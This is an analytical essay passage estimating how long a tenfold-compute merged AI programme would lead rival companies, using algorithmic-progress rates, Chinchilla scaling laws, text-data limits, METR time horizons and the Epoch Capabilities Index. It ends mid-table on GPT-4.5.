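The analysis takes a fixed score on a composite of ten benchmarks and finds the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. A line through those runs shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. Repeating this for different scores gives rates with a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x, but they range from 2x at one score to 30,000x at another. In the discussion under MIRI's post, a critic blamed the results on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that had used a lot of compute for their quality. The author removed both, which left the median at 16x and lowered the average to 44x,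 so they weren't the main cause. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on these benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was. The author's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

Even if 20x is right, it doesn't belong in the formula, because it measures how quickly others can match an existing result with less compute. Latecomers know the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train a small model on a big one's answers (distillation). In the baseline, nobody has trained the programme's model, so the separate companies have to reach its level for the first time, with their own largest runs. Catch-up rates would matter for rivals outside the programme, who could learn from its model once it existed.

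### Do compute and methods simply multiply?

Multiplying g by a assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues (2024) also tried versions of their formula that let the relationship between size and loss change over time. These predicted nearly as well as the version they chose, so their data can't show whether the assumption holds. The 2025 benchmark study makes the same assumption because its researchers didn't have enough data to test it.

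*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small models of two designs: the transformer, which almost all current language models use, and the LSTM, an older design that the transformer replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2017's training runs gives a ratio of about 77. At the scale of 2023's, the ratio is about 352, even for transformers trained with the older recipe from OpenAI.

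The Chinchilla recipe also gains more at larger scale. It makes little difference at the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but Gundlach and colleagues put its gain at 3.7 times at 2023 scale. Most later refinements to the transformer had small effects and saved about the same fraction of compute at every size. The savings from different methods also overlap. If they multiplied, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but together they cut it by only 7.9.

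Together, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of that reduction comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, whose benefits grow with scale. The other improvements together contribute only a factor of 2.6 over the whole period. The total is uncertain, because Tadepalli quotes a factor of 6,930 from the same work, possibly from another version.

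This matters for the lead because the programme's model is ten times bigger as well. If the companies find no new methods after T and just keep training bigger transformers, with compute growing 4.1x a year (the rate Gundlach and colleagues use), the transformer's advantage over an LSTM still grows by about 63 per cent a year because the runs are getting bigger. Putting a = 1.63 into the formula gives a lead of 14.5 months. But the programme is training a transformer too, and its tenfold run gets the larger advantage immediately. The companies can match it only by training a run of the same size, which takes them 19.6 months to reach. The a in the formula should therefore include only the gains that would have come with the size of the run held fixed.

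It's unclear how much of the measured progress passes that test. Counting only the 2.6 times that doesn't depend on scale would make *a* about 1.09x a year and the lead 17 months. That excludes too much, because the transformer was a real discovery. At 2017 compute levels, switching to it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 without a larger run. Tadepalli's pool includes the 1.09x figure, and leaving it out raises his rate from 2.5x to 3.0x. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and better training data, which would raise *a*.

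Suppose, for example, that a is 3x and that half of it, in logarithms, comes only from growing runs. The rate to use is then 1.7x, which gives a lead of 13.5 months at g = 4.5. An a of 2x to 3x seems easiest to defend. At that rate, a tenfold step gives a lead of about 11 to 15 months if baseline growth is 3x to 4x a year, which is plausible for a step in 2027. The lead could be longer if some methods help only at very large scale, since the programme could use them before anyone else.

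These rates are averages over many years, but methods improve unevenly. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer alone was worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run. One discovery of that size, made soon after T, would let the separate companies match the programme's model with their next run. If they found nothing new, they would have to wait for compute growth alone to close the gap.

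## Predicting the fall in loss from scaling laws

Effective compute shows when the separate companies would catch up with the merged programme, but not how much better the programme's model would be until then. For pretraining, researchers estimate this difference with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and training compute.

If everyone's loss follows the same curve, a scaling law doesn't change the lead, because the baseline still matches the bigger model once the baseline's effective compute has grown tenfold. The law helps estimate the size of the gain and check whether there is enough text for the bigger run.

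### How researchers fit a scaling law

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it can't find the best design by trial and error at full scale. Researchers instead train many smaller models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the loss of the planned run.

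Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how loss falls as training compute grows in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. They found that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, when the compute is divided well between model size and length of training. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. The trend showed no sign of bending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

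For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times bigger and only 1.8 times as much text. The Chinchilla recipe later replaced this split. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trace part of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues measured short runs. They used the loss partway through long runs, which is higher than the final loss of a run planned to be that short. This distorted the comparison between adding parameters and adding text.

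### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training text. Together they make up the reducible loss. (E and A are constants here, unrelated to effective compute.) The fitted values are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

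Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a bigger model means less text. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent bigger and cuts the text by 1 per cent. The second term shrinks by α per cent of itself and the third grows by β per cent of itself. At the best split these changes cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The two terms must therefore stay in the same ratio as the budget grows, which means that both have to shrink by the same factor. If a tenfold budget multiplies parameters by n and text by d, then n × d = 10 and n^α = d^β. Solving these gives

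n = 10^(β/(α+β)) and d = 10^(α/(α+β))

and both terms, and so the whole reducible loss, shrink by a factor of 10^(−αβ/(α+β)). In general, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the constants above, the exponent is −0.155.

### From 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a tenfold increase in compute from there multiplies parameters by 2.9 and training text by 3.5, and cuts reducible loss by 30 per cent.

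These constants are inaccurate because the original fitting program stopped before it found the best ones, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13 per cent at a typical dataset size. (The unrounded value comes from comments in the paper's source files.) Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours off a published chart, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

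| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.88 to 2.5 trillion | 2.3 to 7.5 trillion |
| Training text (tokens) | 94 to 329 trillion | 36 to 110 trillion |
| Reducible loss | 0.079 to 0.055 (down 30%) | 0.047 to 0.031 (down 34%) |
| Total loss | 1.772 to 1.749 (down 1.3%) | 1.864 to 1.848 (down 0.85%) |

Total loss barely moves because, at this scale, the formula's E term makes up nearly all of it, and more compute cannot reduce E. With the original constants, reducible loss is only 4.5 per cent of the total before the step, so cutting it by 30 per cent lowers total loss by 1.3 per cent. Loss is an average of logarithms, so it can be converted into a probability. With the same constants, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 17.0 to 17.4 per cent.

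The formula covers only pretraining. If a developer spends part of its training compute on reinforcement learning, the pretraining run is smaller, with fewer parameters and less text.

### How far the curve stretches

Both fits come from training runs far smaller than these. The largest budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Even training their biggest model on their biggest dataset would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the run after the tenfold jump is 100,000 times larger than that.

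Over such distances, curves that fit the small runs equally well can give very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case, which is already more than the tenfold step itself, and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread comes from weak fitting, since the standard method's error was 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But in a test on artificial data, two curves within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

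The errors in predicted loss are also large compared with a 1 per cent fall. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions for the runs furthest from the fitted ones were off by about 2.5 per cent on one set of models and 5.2 per cent on another. Some of that error should cancel when comparing two runs, because a curve that is too high at 5 × 10^26 FLOP is probably too high at 5 × 10^27 as well.

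Extrapolation has worked over smaller increases in compute. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law that predicted the losses of five later runs to within 1 per cent, the largest of which used 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. For language models, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a successful test at eight times the largest compute used in the fit.

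The proportional fall in reducible loss is the most consistent of these predictions. The two sets of constants give 30 and 34 per cent, and when Besiroglu and colleagues restored five excluded outlier runs, their constants gave 36 per cent. The fall in total loss is less certain because it depends heavily on E, which nobody can measure directly.

### Whether there is enough text

The two fits disagree most about how much text a big run needs. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the original constants imply about 106 tokens per parameter and the refitted ones about 16. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio anywhere between 4 and 40 for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, which don't use the formula, pointed to around 20, and that became the rule of thumb. Combining it with C = 6 × N × D gives

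D = √(20 × C / 6)

so text grows with the square root of compute, and a tenfold step needs 3.2 times as much.

| Training compute | Original constants | Refitted constants | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 94 trillion | 36 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 329 trillion | 110 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 1,150 trillion | 339 trillion | 408 trillion |

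The last row matters because the separate companies may already be training at around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, if growth has stayed on trend since early 2025. A tenfold step would then mean a run of around 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate how much public text exists. In a later revision, they multiply the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average length of a page to get about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model. But training on the same text several times can have the same effect as having three to five times as much. After both adjustments, the stock comes to around 400 trillion tokens in 2028, their median date for its exhaustion.

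By the rule of thumb, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would use about a third of that stock, and a run of 5 × 10^28 would use all of it. With the original constants, the larger run would need almost three times the stock. Developers often use more text than the rule suggests because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Villalobos and colleagues expect the text to run out at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP if developers train at five times the recommended ratio. They add that the largest models tend to stay closer to that ratio because extra training is expensive at that size.

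Without new text, a single tenfold step in compute would still deliver most of the predicted fall in loss. Suppose that the programme starts from the best split at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and spends all the extra compute on a model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text. By the formula, reducible loss falls by 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 30 to 34 per cent at the best split. A run at the best split would get the same fall from about 6.3 times the compute. A second tenfold step on the same text would cut reducible loss by only 15 to 18 per cent.

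The programme's lead depends on whether the separate companies can find more text. If they are just as short of text, they need ten times the compute to match the programme, which takes about 18 months if compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms don't improve. If they can get more text in the meantime, they need only 6.3 times the compute, which takes about 15 months.

Paying people to write would add little. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. By the rule of thumb, the run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP needs more text than that. Private text is more plentiful. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, enough to delay the shortage by about a year and a half. However, training on people's messages would be a serious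 breach of privacy, and the text belongs to rival companies, so a single run is unlikely to get all of it. A merger that included Google and Meta would ease the ownership problem, but the breach of privacy would remain.

Epoch AI estimates that images and video add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. This depends on how compactly future models can encode a picture, and nobody knows how much models learn about language from video. Epoch estimates that all the data available by 2030, including repeated text, will amount to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The low end would support a run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly more than the largest run in the table.

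Developers can also train models on AI-written text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day when Villalobos and colleagues made their estimate. Training on such text works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, models that train repeatedly on the output of other models can become worse and more uniform.

Epoch AI estimates how much compute an existing model would need to write the training text for a new model with ten times its training compute. The old model's ordinary output isn't good enough. If it reasons step by step, it uses about ten times as much compute per answer and writes roughly as well as a model trained with ten times as much. Producing the whole training set this way takes about as much compute as the new training run. A programme with a fixed compute budget would therefore have to use half of it to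 write the text. That would leave a fivefold step, which would give about 70 per cent as many months of progress as a tenfold one. Epoch AI called this estimate very speculative, and in 2024 it knew of no successful use of the method in pretraining a leading model.

### What a small fall in loss is worth

A 1 per cent fall in loss sounds like a poor return on ten times the compute, and the philosopher Toby Ord makes this case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, he calculates that halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. By this measure, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and Ord points out that computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. He considers the Hoffmann curve worse, because it bends away from a power law towards even smaller returns. In his view,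 algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for each level of quality about threefold a year, but doesn't change how quickly that compute rises from one level to the next. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers, he added that a second halving would take another factor of a million and a third would probably be "game over".

The arithmetic is right, but total loss is an odd thing to try to halve. If E is about 1.7 or 1.8, no model could go from a loss of 3 to 1.5 on that text, and a perfect model's loss would be only slightly lower than a current model's. By contrast, the fitted exponents imply that reducible loss halves with every 50 to 90 times more compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. If each model had used the best split, each step would have roughly halved the reducible loss,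 and Ord agrees that each was a clear leap in ability.

Hoffmann and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they changed the loss while holding compute fixed. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss in predicting Wikipedia text was about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0, and 65.1 per cent on BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and language tasks, against Gopher's 54.4. A small fall in loss therefore came with a large improvement in what the model could do.

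How far this applies to a step at the frontier depends on how one compares the two falls in loss. The same formula can estimate both falls with either set of constants.

| | Chinchilla compared with Gopher | Tenfold step from 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 0.026 to 0.046 | 0.016 to 0.024 |
| Share of reducible loss removed | 14 to 17% | 30 to 34% |

The tenfold step lowers the loss by a little over half as much as the move from Gopher to Chinchilla, but it removes about twice as large a share of the reducible loss. If ability follows the absolute fall, the gains from each tenfold step should keep shrinking, as Ord expects. If ability follows the share removed, each step should bring about as much as the last. The second view is somewhat appealing because the errors that remain in a good model are probably the ones that take the most knowledge or reasoning to fix. But the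 share depends on the value of E. The formula can't show which view is right, because it contains no measure of ability.

Small falls in loss seem to lead to predictable gains on benchmarks, at least over short extrapolations. In the language-model test at eight times the fitted compute, the new model's benchmark score fell on the curve the researchers had predicted from smaller versions of it. The same work gives a reason to doubt Ord's claim about algorithms. The researchers' method, which enlarges a model during training, needed 1.6 times less compute than the standard method at 10^20 FLOP, and they extrapolated from their fitted curves that the saving would reach 2.7 times by 10^25 FLOP. If that extrapolation holds, some new methods slow the growth in the compute needed to reduce loss, as the switch from the LSTM to the transformer did.

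Poor returns to compute would make the lead on a loss curve worth less, but wouldn't shorten it. The separate companies would face the same poor returns while catching up, so the programme would be ahead by the same number of months but by a smaller gain. Ord acknowledges, though, that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures of its quality. A slightly lower loss might make a model reliable at a job it used to fail, and companies would pay a lot for that.

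## Predicting the gain in measured capability

A lower loss matters only if it makes the model more capable. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both go back far enough to show how fast each company's best models are already improving. It is harder to isolate how much ten times the compute would add at a fixed date.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gets from these tasks to a time horizon. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, usually about four in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.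 For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

A model then attempts the tasks repeatedly without help, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, however long the model itself takes. More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes.

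A time horizon measures the human labour that tasks require, and only for the kind of task in the suite. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote for METR that people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Single estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

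The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon measurement, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. Kwa notes that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. According to METR's January 2026 update, as quoted by Tadepalli, the leading models' horizon doubled every 196 days (interval 162 to 223) over 2019 to 2025 and has doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161) since 2023. People usually round these to seven and four months.

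### What ten times the compute adds to the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Compute and horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with a model of how research compute produces better methods, those steady rates imply a power law:

time horizon = constant × (A × C)^γ

A × C is effective compute. The elasticity, γ, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and methods stay the same.

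Measuring γ requires models that differ in compute and almost nothing else. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and each developer trained its models in nearly the same way. The researchers ran METR's own tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does. For the rest, they estimated horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Because a model counts once for each benchmark, the points provide less independent evidence than 30 separate models would.

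They then fitted a line to the logarithms of horizon and compute, using one slope for all 30 points and a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation that the constants did not explain.

The points level off a little at the top, possibly because Llama 3.1's fixed stock of text was too small for the biggest model. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss from its size and amount of training text. They then worked out the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best split between the two. Plotting the horizons against this adjusted compute raised R² to 0.949. The slope, which is the elasticity, was about 0.454.

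At that elasticity, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings. If the separate companies' best model had Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the programme's model would reach about 13 hours 40 minutes. The programme's lead is the time the companies need to catch up, which is between 10 and 11 months if horizons double every seven months and 6 months if they double every four.

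These leads assume the programme can find enough text for the best split. Without new text, the tenfold jump is equivalent to only a 6.3-fold one, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 instead of 2.8, and the lead falls to about 8 months at the slower pace or 5 at the faster one.

The 10-month estimate is close to the effective-compute estimate when algorithms improve about 3x a year, but it isn't independent confirmation. In the power law, an increase in effective compute has the same effect on the horizon whether it comes from chips or from methods, so the elasticity cancels out and the lead is again log(10) / log(g × a). The advantage of using horizons is that METR can observe how fast they grow.

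### A four-month doubling needs implausible algorithms

Rearranging the power law shows how fast algorithms must have improved to produce a given growth in horizons:

log(a) = log(yearly horizon growth) / γ − log(g)

The table uses an elasticity of 0.454 and compute growth of 5x a year.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon growth per year | Algorithmic progress needed | Worth of a tenfold step |
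|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 2.7x | 10.6 months |
| 196 days | 3.6x | 3.4x | 9.7 months |
| 131 days | 6.9x | 14x | 6.5 months |
| 4 months | 8x | 20x | 6.0 months |

The long-run trend is consistent with the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, but the recent trend isn't. It implies twentyfold algorithmic progress a year, more than three times the highest central estimate among the standard studies. If compute grew more slowly, at 3x a year, algorithms would have had to improve 33x. So either the elasticity of 0.454 doesn't describe current frontier models, or methods improved unusually fast, or the horizon measure itself has shifted.

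Suppose the elasticity estimate is wrong and algorithms do improve 3x a year. A four-month doubling then requires an elasticity of about 0.77. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by nearly six, or 2.5 doublings, which at four months each gives a 10-month lead again. The six-month answer combines an elasticity from older open models with a growth rate from newer closed ones, so it is right only if that elasticity also holds for the newer models.

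Tadepalli combines data from both periods in the opposite way. He takes Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in horizons, leaving 54 per cent for compute, and applies that split to the faster growth since 2023. If the split still holds, compute's contribution must have sped up along with that of algorithms. Since compute itself didn't grow faster, the elasticity would have to be about 0.7, and the lead would again be about 10 months.

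Reinforcement learning could explain the jump without any change in how much capability a given increase in compute adds. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024, and that growth in its own index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from just before that shift. If reinforcement learning started as a small part of training, developers could have scaled it up many times over in a year while total training compute grew only fivefold. Horizons would then have grown faster than expected from the growth in total compute, until reinforcement learning took up a large part of the run.

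On this account the four-month doubling is temporary. A tenfold step would be worth about six months during the burst and closer to ten once the baseline slowed. The timing fits only loosely, since Epoch AI dates the break to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The method that found a similar break also reported one, on average, in 38 per cent of tests on artificial data with no speed-up.

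Part of the speed-up may come from how horizons are measured. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a curve that lets a task's difficulty for an AI rise unevenly with the time it takes a person. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly harder for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of its successors' rapid progress came from crossing this easier stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicts held-out results better than METR's. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the flat stretch can't explain fast growth beyond 30 minutes.

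The flat stretch also makes the elasticity of 0.454 less certain. If the larger Llama and Qwen models were passing through that stretch, extra compute would have lengthened their horizons more than it would for a model that already handles tasks of several hours, and 0.454 would be too high for frontier models.

*How to game the METR plot* complains that developers train their models on the kinds of task METR uses, especially machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. It adds that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes lengthened a horizon considerably. Kwa shares some of this worry, writing that most of the longer tasks lack human timings and that if METR has misjudged their lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

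The most likely of these explanations seems to be a burst from reinforcement learning combined with an elasticity above 0.454. Measurement problems probably contributed, but the speed-up also appears in an index that covers many more subjects than METR's tasks. Six months therefore looks like the low end for the lead.

### Flattening at the top and the sixteen-hour limit

The correction for text removed only part of the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also fitted a version in which the elasticity changes with the size of the run:

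elasticity = β × C^ρ

When ρ is zero, this reduces to the straight line. The fitted ρ was negative, so each tenfold increase lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the one before. R² rose to 0.972, but with so few points, an extra parameter would improve the fit somewhat even if the true line were straight. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence consistent with a constant elasticity but not decisive, since it comes from scaling up only two families.

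If the bend is real, it matters for a step at the frontier, where runs are larger than any in the sample. An elasticity that had fallen to 0.3 would make the tenfold step worth one doubling, or four to seven months. The bend also matters for forecasts: Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a slowdown in compute growth would delay a one-week horizon by two years with the straight line and by seven with the bent one.

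A lower elasticity makes recent growth harder to explain. At 0.3, with compute growing 5x a year, algorithms would have to improve about 200x a year for the horizon to double every four months, which is implausible. If returns to compute are flattening, bigger training runs must account for very little of the recent gains in horizon, and the eighteen-month figure would overstate the lead by even more.

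METR's current tasks can't be used to test the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in compute made now. METR says readings above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and its public plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model at about that limit. Any model that starts above five and a half hours would pass 16 hours if its horizon grew 2.8 times, so checking the prediction would require longer tasks. Below the limit, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 11 times the bottom, a far wider range than the 2.8-fold gain. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because the models succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

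### The same step on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has no link to human time. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and then choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Old and new models rarely take the same tests, but enough models have taken overlapping tests for the method to put them all on one scale. Epoch AI sets that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This would make the index easier to use here than a horizon, whose doublings may differ in difficulty.

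Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by 14 points a year, but it doesn't publish how many points ten times the compute would add at a fixed date. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* has the nearest published figures. It finds that with each tenfold increase in compute, scores rise by about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by about 17 on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. But the comparison mixes models of different ages, so some of these gains come from better algorithms rather than more compute.

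A cleaner estimate comes from k, the slope of ability against the log of compute in the Rosetta Stone study by Ho and colleagues. Its average value is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute raises ability by 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 release) and GPT-5 fix the ECI scale and are 20 points apart on it. Their abilities in the study are 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 units equal 20 points and one unit equals about 24. This conversion gives OpenAI's o3, which has an ability of 2.51, a score of 146.7, close to the 146.76 that Epoch AI lists.

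A tenfold step therefore adds about 9 points, a lead of 8 months at 14 points a year. In the study's own units, the best models gained 0.55 a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67), which puts the lead between 7 and 10 months. The step is about the distance from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5. It is also about twice the gap between the ten best models when Ho and colleagues wrote, so the merged programme would be clearly ahead of everyone else. The gain should be measurable, because the index's interval for a model like Claude Opus 4.5 extends only about 3 points either side.

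The three Llama families vary widely around the average. The last column of the table uses a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to predict METR's horizon from ability, in which the horizon is proportional to exp(3.69 × ability).

| Family | Slope k | Gain from a tenfold step | Lead at 14 points a year | Equivalent rise in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9.9 points | 8.5 months | 4.6 times |
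| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 points | 9.4 months | 5.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 points | 5.6 months | 2.8 times |
| Average | 0.168 | 9.2 points | 7.9 months | 4.2 times |

Llama 3.1 alone gives 2.8 times, the same as Whitfill and colleagues' experiment, which also used Llama 3.1. The match may be partly luck, because Whitfill and colleagues corrected for Llama 3.1's fixed stock of text and Ho and colleagues didn't. The two older families point to larger gains. Converted to elasticities, their slopes are 0.66 and 0.74, close to the 0.77 needed to reconcile a four-month doubling with algorithms that improve 3x a year. This is only weak evidence that 0.454 is too low. The older families are small samples of weak models, and the conversion formula is a rough fit, with an R² of 0.85, across models that used different methods.

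The index has its own weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open models may do so more aggressively. If developers tuned every size of model in a family equally, the slope between sizes would be unaffected, but the yearly pace at the frontier would still look too fast and the lead too short. The index also combines all abilities into one number. Claude models score higher than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on a benchmark that uses images. A merged programme that used its extra compute for coding could therefore be more than 8 months ahead in coding.

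The assumed pace of progress affects the estimate more than any of this. The baseline should include reasoning models, because the separate companies would keep training them while they caught up. At the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, a 9-point step would be worth 18 months, which matches the usual answer by coincidence. The lead would reach 18 months on this index only if those companies' gains from reinforcement learning ran out soon after the merger.

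## Checking the prediction against past tenfold jumps

Formulas fitted to small or older models imply that a tenfold increase in training compute is worth between six months and a little over a year of progress. Developers have also trained models with about ten times the compute of earlier ones, and the capabilities of those models test the prediction more directly.

Past tenfold jumps aren't a clean test of the prediction, because the bigger run always came later. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If methods improved 3x a year over those 23 months, the improvement was equivalent to about eight times the compute, nearly as much as a tenfold jump. A clean test would compare two runs at the same date with the same methods, but no developer has published such a pair at the frontier. Older jumps are even less useful because methods have changed more since then.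 For example, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 2020 came before developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

### GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle of the estimated range for GPT-4.5 is about 2 × 10^26, roughly ten times as much, but OpenAI has disclosed so little about GPT-4.5 that the increase could have been anywhere from 2.4 to 24 times.

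OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, a smaller model from 2024, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from a few weeks before, but not with GPT-4. The last column of the table gives the rise in the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), because a gain from 80 to 85 per cent is harder to get than one from 50 to 55.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Rise in odds, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 |
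|---|---|---|---|---|
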